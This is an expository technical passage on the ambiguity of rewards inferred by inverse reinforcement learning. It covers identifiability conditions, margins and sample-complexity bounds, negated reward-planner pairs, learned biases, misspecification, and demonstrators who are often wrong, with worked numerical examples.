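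A fixed number of steps and a known reward at the end can take the place of a second expert. Cao and colleagues study this case, extending a 2021 result by Kim and others. The expert's last choice depends only on immediate rewards, while her earlier choices also depend on future rewards, so her behaviour changes much as it would if her discount factor changed. The method needs enough variety in the paths she could take, and it assumes that the reward doesn't change over time.

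### Restricting what the reward can depend on

The learner can also narrow the family by assuming that the reward may depend on the state but not on the action. In the example, only the room reward then remains. Demonstrations can partly test this assumption. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, the expert's preference for B can come only from B's future value, so it must be equally strong in both rooms. An expert who headed for B 80 per cent of the time from A but only 60 per cent from B would contradict the assumption.

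An action-independent reward is not always unique. Suppose a worker alternates between a workplace and a home, and can choose only which workplace and which home. Adding 1 to the reward of every workplace and subtracting 1/γ from that of every home does not change her choices, because the two changes cancel over each cycle. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition that excludes such cases. For deterministic environments, it requires a chain of links connecting all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state.

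Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same restriction. Its classifier uses a score made up of a state reward and a shaping term, which training is meant to separate. Kang examines the case where training succeeds completely and the classifier can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert. The score then equals ln π(a|s), which could be computed directly from the frequencies of the expert's actions. Recovering the reward from this score requires deterministic transitions, linked states and a true reward that depends only on the state. If transitions are random, the score depends on which next state occurs but ln π(a|s) does not, so the classifier may be unable to represent the correct score.

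Economists more often fix the reward of one action in every state, which determines v and with it all the other rewards. In Rust's study of bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Kang notes that the assumption doesn't limit the behaviour the model can describe, but a wrong value still distorts the rest of the reward. If the room reward is the true one and an analyst sets the reward for "stay" to zero in both rooms, the fitted reward is 2.77 for moving from A to B and −2.77 for moving back. It reproduces the expert's 80 per cent exactly, but when the buttons' effects are swapped, it predicts that she heads for B less than 2 per cent of the time, when the true figure is still 80 per cent.

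Another restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so that the learner has to find only d weights. Rolland and colleagues extend the rank test to this case. If no combination of the features produces a constant reward, the test can show that the reward is determined exactly, including its overall level.

They applied this to a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of exogenous productivity. Two experts who faced different amounts of random variation in productivity gave 552 independent equations, far short of the 799 needed. The 20 productivity levels account for only 20 of the 248 free directions that remain, so most of the ambiguity must come from elsewhere, probably from the similarity of the two environments. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output,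 remaining capital and investment, the extended test gave 803, the full number for 400 states and three features, so the three weights were exactly identifiable.

### What the simulations show

Cao and colleagues demonstrated the ambiguity with a randomly generated problem of ten states and five actions. They gave the learner the expert's exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. With one expert and a discount factor of 0.95, the fitted policy matched the true one to within a few ten-thousandths in all six runs, but the fitted reward was wrong. After they added a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the learner consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. They attribute the remaining error to the optimiser.

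Rolland and colleagues checked their test on 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, and found the required rank of 35 (2·18 − 1) in every one. Random environments may be unusually favourable, since each action leads to an unrelated mixture of states. But the test also succeeded on a more structured problem, a grid of 100 squares in which moves sometimes go astray. Demonstrations from two experts identified the reward there if the experts differed either in how often their moves went astray or in their discount factors.

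All these experts were simulated and followed the assumed model of behaviour exactly, so the simulations confirm the algebra but don't show how well it applies to people. Rolland and colleagues show that their results also hold when another strongly convex function replaces entropy, which makes the theory less dependent on one formula for inconsistency. The theory still applies only when experts share a reward and differ in known ways.

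### When the ambiguity matters

Whether the remaining ambiguity is a problem depends on what the learned reward is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitating an expert from understanding her preferences. A false reward that produces the right behaviour is enough only for imitation.

In Skalse and colleagues' framework, a source of data is sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result when used for that purpose. Demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, at least for the states that the data cover. Potential shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. In the original two rooms, a learner that maximised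 any of the three rewards would always head for B.

The choice of reward matters once the buttons' effects are swapped. Suppose the room reward is the true one and the learner has learned the button reward. In the original rooms it behaves exactly like the expert and spends 80 per cent of its time in B. After the swap it keeps pressing the buttons its reward favours, so it spends 80 per cent of its time in A. This is as bad as the result of a mirrored solution, even though the learned reward was never reversed and no test in the original rooms could have shown that it was wrong.

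Economists face this problem when they predict the effect of a new policy. A record of investors' trades may be enough to predict their future trades under present rules, but Rolland and colleagues point out that predicting how they would respond to a tax on each trade requires knowing their actual preferences.

The ambiguity is greater if the reward can also depend on the next state, so that R(s, a) becomes R(s, a, s′). The expert's behaviour then depends only on the average of R over the possible next states, and rewards for transitions that never happen are unconstrained. In the original rooms, pressing "move" in A always leads to B, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for pressing "move" and staying in A, which is what happens after the swap. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment, a reward that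 fits the old data perfectly can have any average value over the new transitions.

However, a learner doesn't need to identify the reward fully to find the best policy for one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether observing a third expert in the new environment would narrow the set of rewards any further. If not, every reward that fits the first two experts also gives the best policy in the new environment.

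They tested this on a grid with wind, where the reward is never fully identifiable because the wind's direction is exogenous. Each expert faced a different pattern of winds, and each one added, up to the fourth, narrowed the set of possible rewards. Further experts did not narrow it, and a reward fitted to the first four produced the right policy under winds that none of them had experienced. In the firm's investment problem, the learner observed experts with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. It could not identify their reward without knowing the features, but it could still predict an expert's behaviour when the shocks were 0.6, fifteen times the largest it had observed.

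## Margins and sample size when learning from demonstrations

In a short record of choices, an expert may happen to pick the worse option more often than the better one, leading the learner to conclude that the worse option has the higher reward. The amount of data needed to avoid this error depends on how consistently she picks the better option. Learning how much better that option is can take far more data, or a different kind of data.

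### Two arms

The following calculation is ours. An expert chooses repeatedly between two arms and picks the better one with probability ½ + m, where m is positive. The learner assumes that the arm she picks more often is the better one. Count each pick of the better arm as 1 and each pick of the other as 0. The long-run average is ½ + m, so the learner can go wrong only if the average over n choices falls short of this by at least m. Hoeffding's inequality gives

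P(wrong direction) ≤ exp(−2nm²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln 20/(2m²), or about 1.5/m². If an expert picks the better arm 80 per cent of the time, m = 0.3 and 17 observations give 95 per cent confidence. If the expert picks it 55 per cent of the time, m = 0.05 and 600 observations are needed. The inequality overestimates these numbers. Exact binomial probabilities show that 7 and about 270 observations are enough, but these also grow roughly as 1/m².

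Under the entropy model with λ = 1, the expert who chooses the better arm 55 per cent of the time values it only 0.2 more than the other. For differences this small, m is about a quarter of the difference in reward, so halving the difference halves m and quadruples the data needed.

### The reward with the largest margin

If the expert never errs, one observation in each state reveals her policy. The learner may still lack a model of how actions change the state, and it has to choose among the rewards that fit her policy.

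Ng and Russell's method compares the expert's policy with single deviations from it, in which the agent takes another action once and then follows the expert again. The policy is optimal if no deviation raises its value. When the reward depends only on the state, the loss from a deviation is proportional to a weighted sum of the rewards, F·R, where the weights F come from the transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) conditions of the form F·R ≥ 0. A zero reward meets all of them, so to avoid it the method finds the deviation with the smallest loss in each state and chooses the rewards that maximize the sum of these losses, with a cap on each reward and a penalty on large ones.

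Suppose a customer always chooses coffee when she could also have tea or salt water. With rewards capped between −1 and 1 and a small penalty, the maximum-margin method assigns 1 to coffee and −1 to both tea and salt water. If the café runs out of coffee, a learner with this reward has no preference between the other two. A reward of 1 for coffee, 0.9 for tea and −1 for salt water fits her choices equally well. The method has selected one compatible reward, and the large margin comes from the cap rather than from her choices. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* that an observed choice shows that an action is optimal but not how much worse the others are.

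### Separability

A margin helps when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each set of weights F as a point. Some nonzero reward makes the expert's policy optimal if all these points lie on one side of a plane through the origin or on the plane itself. No such reward exists if the points surround the origin. If the origin lies on the boundary of the region they span, such a reward exists, but the policy always ties with another one. A tiny error in the estimated transitions can then make the problem unsolvable, so no finite sample guarantees an answer.

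Their theorem covers the remaining case, in which the origin lies outside the region. It requires some reward R\*, with absolute values that add up to 1, such that

F·R\* ≥ κ > 0

for every state and every alternative action. The number κ is the separability margin. The learner then looks for the smallest reward, again measured by the sum of absolute values, that satisfies F̂·R ≥ 1 for the estimated weights F̂.

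Let e be the largest error in any weight. Then F̂·R\* is at least κ − e, so R\*/(κ − e) meets all the estimated conditions. The learner's reward R̂ is no larger than this, which gives

F·R̂ ≥ 1 − e/(κ − e).

The right-hand side is at least zero if e ≤ κ/2, a threshold of the same form as ε ≤ η/2 in interaction-grounded learning. To reach it with probability 1 − δ, Komanduru and Honorio require

(64/(ακ²))·(((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)²·ln(4nk/δ)

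samples, where α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state in one step from the start. With α, κ and γ fixed, this is their O(n² log(nk)) bound. But α can't stay fixed as n grows, because k actions cannot give each of n states a probability above k/n. For a fixed number of actions, the full expression therefore grows at least as fast as n³.

The formula is also very conservative. In the two-room example, an expert who always heads for B gives κ = 1. With γ = 0.5, α = ½ and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 26,600 samples. A learner that knew each button always has the same effect could learn everything from four presses.

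The theorem guarantees that the learned reward makes the expert's policy optimal in the true environment, possibly tied with other policies. It doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one. Komanduru and Honorio use the samples only to estimate the environment, since they take the expert's policy as given.

### Estimating every reward that fits

A learner can avoid choosing one reward arbitrarily by estimating the whole feasible reward set. It estimates the transitions and the expert's policy, then keeps every reward that fits the estimates. Metelli and colleagues (2021) evaluated the estimated set against chosen reference rewards. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter measure, the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets.

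The Hausdorff distance between the estimated set of rewards and the correct set is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their greatest difference for any state, action and time step. Measuring in both directions helps detect useless estimates, such as one that misses no correct rewards because it contains every possible reward, or one that includes no incorrect rewards because it contains only the zero reward.

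Take a problem with S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, where the learner knows the expert's policy and can try any action in any state. Metelli and colleagues prove that, in the hardest such problems, bringing the Hausdorff distance down to ε with probability 1 − δ takes a number of samples of at least the order of

(H³SA/ε²)·(ln(1/δ) + S).

Trying every action equally often in every state and at every step achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

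In one of the hard problems behind the lower bound, nearly every action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. A single action that the expert never takes makes one outcome slightly more likely. The learner has to find this action, because a large enough reward for that outcome would make the expert's choice a mistake. So even a learner that knows the expert's policy needs data about actions the expert doesn't take.

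The upper and lower bounds agree in form but differ greatly in size. For 10 states, 5 actions, 12 steps, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1/32, the lower bound is about 31,000 samples, while the guarantee for equal sampling requires about 9 billion. Storing every state in a table also becomes impractical in large problems. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) bounds the Hausdorff distance for rewards built from d features, with error terms that depend on d.

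Restricting the rewards can make the estimate less stable. Suppose an expert always pulls a lever that leads to a red room 51 per cent of the time and to a blue room otherwise, while a second lever leads to each room half the time. If rewards depend only on the room, she must like red at least as much as blue. A learner that estimates her lever's chance of red at 49 per cent will conclude the opposite. By the two-arm formula with m = 0.01, the learner needs about 15,000 pulls of her lever to be 95 per cent sure of avoiding this error.

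The example adapts one by Metelli and colleagues, who show that such jumps don't occur when the reward may also depend on the action. A small reward for pulling the lever itself can then explain her choice, so a small error in the transitions changes the set of compatible rewards only slightly. With unlimited data, assuming that the reward depends only on the state removes much of the ambiguity, but the assumption also allows a small estimation error to reverse the answer. Requiring a minimum margin between actions creates a similar sensitivity, because in a long enough problem a small error can leave no reward that meets the requirement.

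The feasible set also depends on the assumption that the expert maximises expected reward. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a captain who likes port A best but is prone to steering errors. An error on the direct route to A could take the ship into dangerous waters, so the captain sails for port B by a path that leaves more room for mistakes. The captain's true reward lies outside the standard feasible set, so more data would not recover it.

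### A faster rate, and the distance it applies to

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how quickly a learner can estimate a reward from an expert whose choices are partly random. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps, a positive entropy weight λ, and rewards of the form θ·φ, where φ is a list of d known features and θ a list of bounded weights. The learner minimises

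J\*(θ) − θ·φ̄,

where J\*(θ) is the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can reach, and φ̄ is the average total of each feature over the expert's n recorded trajectories. This is the contest between reward and policy described earlier, with the policy already at its best.

The theorem also assumes that this loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. The loss is flat in a direction exactly when changing the weights that way leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as potential shaping does. The theorem therefore assumes that the data can identify the weights, and shows how fast they do.

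Once n is large enough, the estimate θ̂ satisfies, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

(θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ\*) ≤ d\*/n.

θ\* minimises the loss with unlimited data, H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at θ\*, and d\* is an effective number of dimensions. If the expert follows the model exactly and transitions are deterministic, d\* equals λd. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's measures how easily an observer could tell them apart. It converges to the lowest value possible within the model, with an excess of at most order d\*/(λn). Earlier bounds on this excess fell only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

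For deterministic transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can improve on the order λd/n for the weighted error. With random transitions, d\* can be larger, and they leave open whether an efficient method can reach the best rate. Maximum likelihood might do so, but with finite data and random transitions its objective is different and can be hard to optimise. In one of their examples, two rewards have negative log-likelihoods of 1.29 and 1.48, and the reward halfway between them has a worse value of 1.64.

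The rate describes squared error weighted by the curvature matrix H, so the unweighted error also depends on H. With two arms and λ = 1, the only reward weight is the difference in reward between the arms, and the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert picks the better arm. The curvature is 0.16 for p = 0.8 and 0.0099 for p = 0.99. The weighted squared error is about 1/n in both cases, but after 1,000 choices the typical error in the reward difference is 0.08 for the first expert and 0.32 for the second. The second expert's error is larger because she picks the worse arm too rarely to show how strongly she prefers the better one.

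The fast rate does not remove the dependence on 1/m² either. It applies to a squared error, so the error in the weights still shrinks as 1/√n. The requirement that n be large enough also matters in practice, because an expert who is right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 100 choices. If that happens, the fit keeps improving as the estimated difference grows, and only the bound on the weights limits the estimate.

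Copying the expert's policy directly can be just as efficient. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a rate of d/n for fitting a policy with d features, so learning a reward is more efficient when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. Their results are theoretical, and they report no experiments on practical problems.

A small divergence in the original environment doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, because weights that barely affected the expert's choices in the first may matter a lot in the second. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by fitting one reward to experts in several environments, minimising the total amount by which the experts fall short of optimal under that reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also chooses which environments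 to observe the expert in, under a limited budget.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Some tasks have no expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses worse demonstrators to narrow the feasible set, but it also needs an optimal one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement.

Kim and colleagues' method assigns each demonstrator an upper limit, ε_k, on how far her value falls short of the best possible under the true reward. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within her limit. The method needs no formula for how people make mistakes. To make shortfalls comparable, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

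Another demonstrator can only shrink the surviving set or leave it as it is. She is certain to shrink it if she spends a share α of her time on state-action pairs that nobody visited before, and

ε′ < α/Z,

where ε′ is her limit and Z is the number of pairs already visited. To see why, spread the reward evenly over the visited pairs. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, so it survives their tests. The newcomer falls short by α/Z, so her test removes it. The condition is demanding: with 40 visited pairs and α = 0.2, her declared limit must be below 0.005.

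Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall under any surviving reward. If this gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every surviving reward. They prove that the gap is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal and has a small limit. A second theorem allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal. For every reward that would leave a large gap, it requires a demonstrator whose limit is nearly exact under some correct reward. Switching from that correct reward to the wrong one must also increase the optimal policy's advantage over that demonstrator's policy.

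Covering every situation is not enough to meet this condition, as our example shows. Three situations are equally common and matter equally, and going left is always correct. Each of three demonstrators makes a mistake in a different situation and declares her exact shortfall. The gap is 1/3 with the first demonstrator, 2/9 with two and 1/6 with all three. If each demonstrator is instead correct in only one situation, different for each, together they still show the correct choice in every situation. But under the reversed reward each is wrong once instead of twice, so that reward passes every test by a clear margin and the gap stays at 1/3, the largest value possible here.

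Even if the gap were zero, the set would still contain the constant reward, which is uninformative. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward from this set that gives the demonstrators the greatest average advantage over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. This is another maximum-margin choice, and the baseline serves the same purpose as π_bad in interaction-grounded learning.

The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. In one test, each demonstrator knew how to use a single portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method that treated the pooled data as noisy expert behaviour improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each successive demonstrator knew more portals than the last, both methods improved, to 0.002 for the tested method and 0.330 for the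 maximum-entropy method.

They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers to arithmetic tasks that needed up to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. They measured how often the model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. The new method averaged 70 per cent. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would get, because it rewarded what the demonstrators did most often and so learned to score mistakes above correct answers.

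These results depend on the declared limits. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

### Three different margins

The margin between actions is how much better the expert's choice is than the alternatives, and it determines how much data the learner needs to tell which action is better. The margin is κ in Komanduru and Honorio's theorem and m when the expert sometimes errs.

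The margin between two candidate rewards is how differently they predict the expert's behaviour. It is zero for the button reward and the room reward in the original two rooms, even though the expert clearly prefers one action under both. When two rewards are close together, the curvature of the loss measures this margin.

The margin between competing optima is the lead of the intended solution over the mirrored one. In interaction-grounded learning this is η. With demonstrations, the comparable quantity is how much better the true reward fits than its negation. For two arms and λ = 1, the average lead in log-likelihood per observation is

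2m·ln((½ + m)/(½ − m)).

| Expert picks the better arm | Difference in reward | Observations for 95% confidence in the direction | Average lead over the negated reward | Typical error in the difference after 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 600 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 17 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7 | 4.50 | 0.32 |

Down the table, it becomes easier to learn which arm is better and to reject the negated reward, but the error in the size of the difference between the arms grows fivefold. The 99 per cent expert is therefore best for a learner that only has to choose the better arm, while a learner that has to weigh that arm against a penalty the expert never faced may learn more from an expert who makes more mistakes.

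## Demonstrators who may be wrong: a reward and its negation

Expert demonstrations rule out the reversed reward only if the expert prefers higher reward. But people miss deadlines, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so it would be useful to learn from the data both what a demonstrator wants and how rational she is. Behaviour alone cannot determine both, because someone who maximises a reward acts the same way as someone who minimises its negation.

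### A negative β

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two arms, and the reward of the left arm exceeds that of the right by d. Her rationality parameter β measures how strongly she favours higher reward, and equals 1/λ in the entropy model. She picks the left arm with probability

P(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)).

She chooses at random if β is zero and favours the worse arm if β is negative. The formula contains only the product βd, so β with reward difference d and −β with reward difference −d predict the same choices.

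If the demonstrator picks the left arm 80 per cent of the time, either β is 1 and the left arm is better by 1.39, or β is −1 and the left arm is worse by 1.39. With β fixed at 1, the data ruled out the negated reward. If the learner also fits β, both explanations fit equally well however much data it has.

Observing choices does not change the probabilities a learner initially assigns to the values of β. Suppose β can be only 1 or −1, and the learner assigns a 90 per cent probability to 1 and equal probabilities to d and −d, whichever value β has. Any sequence of choices is then equally probable under both values of β, so after a million choices the learner still assigns exactly 90 per cent to 1.

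A reward and its negation predict the same behaviour in every environment if β is negated too. Adding a second environment therefore doesn't distinguish them, though it could separate the button reward from the room reward.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises this beyond a single parameter. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) equals her observed policy, which the paper assumes the learner knows perfectly.

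Any planner p has a negative planner −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to the negated reward gives (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) fits the demonstrations whenever (p, R) does.

Other pairs fit without describing a plausible person at all. Take the user who always presses left:

- A greedy planner, which chooses the highest immediate reward, fits with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
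- An anti-greedy planner, which chooses the lowest immediate reward, fits with the negative of that reward.
- An indifferent planner, which outputs "press left" under every reward, fits with a reward of zero.

The indifferent planner fits her behaviour equally well when paired with any other reward, so without assumptions about the planner, her behaviour doesn't constrain her reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and others to show that the learner then risks high regret. Whatever policy it follows, some possible reward makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. If one of two buttons is right, for example, pressing at random has exactly half the largest regret.

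### Does the simplest explanation win?

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Any program for a fitting pair becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn a program for the policy into one for any of the three artificial pairs above, so their complexity is within a small constant of the lowest possible. Negating a pair takes only two changes of sign, so the negated pair is about as simple as the original.

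Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the artificial ones, but this is a conjecture, and the result about negated pairs doesn't depend on it. A description of the true pair would have to separate preferences from mistakes in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the bias's exact size and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change her mind when the questions come in a different order. Behaviour doesn't settle these judgements, so a description of the true pair has to contain extra information.

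One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the true pair in one symbol and needs extremely long programs for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their result to languages in which operations such as changing a sign are short, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But designing a language to favour the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

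Our own, stronger objection is that two pairs can be "about as simple" and still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if the changes of sign took 10 bits, the negated pair would be about 1,000 times less likely. But finding a minimum takes no more code than finding a maximum, and a programmer can write down costs as easily as rewards. Which pair is shorter therefore depends on conventions, such as whether the code uses rewards or costs, that carry no information about what the person wants.

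Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem. The greedy planner is slow because it runs the person's policy once for every available action, but the indifferent planner runs it only once, and a planner that can read the reward's source code could find the policy inside it and run that directly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't work either. It excludes the three artificial pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest can meet the requirement, as can the negated pair if the original pair does.

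People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, which they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which are anchors in the terms used here.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and Alice acts rationally under both. If she were a computer program, we could check her code to see whether she estimated her chances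 from the cards or from Bob's confidence. But we would need to know what the variables in the code refer to, and with a human brain we would first have to find out what corresponds to those variables.

### Learning the biases as well

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a learner can infer with a weak anchor. They describe a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

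Shah and colleagues replaced the fixed model of the demonstrator with a planner, a neural network that takes an environment and a reward and outputs a policy. They assumed the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out a separate explanation for every action but not the negated pair, because someone could minimise reward in every task. They therefore tried two ways to anchor the planner. The first trained it on tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed and inferred the rewards of new tasks. The second trained it to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

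The tests used random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had nonzero rewards. The simulated demonstrators were either optimal or had one of five biases. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and one of these didn't anticipate that it would do the same later. One planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident about this. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first method 7,000 came with known rewards. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much true reward the plan earned.

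| Method | Average share of the maximum reward, all 12 demonstrators (%) | Correct predictions of the optimal demonstrator's actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learn both, with no anchor | 2.6 | 72.4 |

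Without an anchor, joint training predicted actions best but inferred an almost useless reward, so anyone who judged the methods only by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the worst one. The near-zero score suggests that the network and the reward had adapted to each other in a way that no ordinary planner could use, since a cleanly negated reward would normally have led the agent to the worst squares and a large loss.

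The learned planner also did worse than an exact one when the demonstrator was optimal. An exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the network-based methods with an anchor recovered between 86 and 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks of the time. They did not test the methods on people, who may also have different biases in different tasks.

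In the second method, the assumption of near-optimality sets only where training starts. The objective itself still gives the negated pair the same score.

### The wrong model of a demonstrator

A learner that infers the sign of β correctly can still have the wrong model of behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate note that the standard models are wrong in most applications. Other researchers try to reduce the error by adding detail to the models or learning them from data. Skalse and Abate study which errors each model can tolerate, as does *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

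Some errors in β do little harm. If β is 1 and the learner assumes 2, it halves its estimate of the reward difference between two arms but still identifies the better one. The error is more serious if β varies between decisions. Suppose a person picks the better option 80 per cent of the time both when shopping and when choosing medical treatment, but her β is 2 for shopping and 0.5 for treatment. The true reward differences are then 0.69 and 2.77. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for both estimates each difference at 1.39, so it treats the two decisions as equally important when the treatment decision matters four times as much.

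A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a reversed reward. Suppose a person chooses a snack worth 1 now over a meal worth 3 in two hours. She discounts by half each hour, so the meal is worth only 0.75 to her now. A learner that assumes no discounting concludes that the meal is worth less than the snack. If it later has to bring her one of them immediately, it brings the snack. The learner ranks the two options backwards even though β is positive and the learner knows it.

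In experiments by Shah and colleagues with a noisily rational demonstrator, the reward inferred under the correct assumption earned 90.7 per cent of the maximum, while the reward inferred by assuming an optimal demonstrator earned 8.5 per cent. If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, a rare mistake counts as strong evidence about what they want.

An irrational demonstrator can also be more informative than a rational one if the learner knows her bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so her choice reveals which one is larger.

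### When most demonstrations are bad

Instead of one person with an unknown β, a learner may have data from many people, some of whom choose badly. Let a share α of them pick the better arm with probability ½ + m, and let the rest pick it with probability ½ − m. The better arm's overall share of choices is then

α(½ + m) + (1 − α)(½ − m) = ½ + (2α − 1)m.

The factor 2α − 1 changes sign at α = 1/2. With m = 0.3, the earlier two-arm formula gave 17 observations for 95 per cent confidence. If 60 per cent of the demonstrators are good, the effective margin falls to 0.06 and the formula gives about 416. If only 40 per cent are good, the margin is −0.06, and more data increases the learner's confidence in the wrong arm.

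The reversal requires the bad demonstrators to be systematically wrong. If they choose at random, the better arm's share is ½ + αm, which stays above one half however few good demonstrators there are.

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) studies the same problem for tasks with many steps. The demonstrations mix expert and non-expert behaviour, and the expert share α is unknown but above one half. A learner that simply matches the demonstrations would copy the mistakes too. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from a comparison set, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the classifier labels as a demonstration.

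In the theory, half of the comparison set is non-expert behaviour and half comes from the learner's current policy. If a share κ of the learner's own behaviour is expert-like, the comparison set has an expert share of κ/2. The classifier uses a symmetric loss, which means that the penalties for a score and for its negative add up to a constant. Let L_E and L_N be its average penalties for labelling expert and non-expert behaviour as demonstrations. The symmetry reduces the training loss to

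½(α − κ/2)·(L_E − L_N) + a constant.

As in interaction-grounded learning, the result is a product whose first factor can change sign. While that factor is positive, the best classifier gives expert behaviour the higher score. Because κ is at most 1, the factor is always positive if α is above one half. If α were 0.4, the factor would turn negative once more than 80 per cent of the learner's behaviour was expert-like, and the best classifier would then give the wrong behaviour the higher score.

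In practice, the learner has no labelled sample of non-expert behaviour, so it trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data, and each supplies the other with demonstrations it classifies as non-expert. The assumption that experts are in the majority then matters even more, because the learner cannot distinguish a data set with 40 per cent expert behaviour from one with 60 per cent in which the labels "expert" and "non-expert" are swapped.

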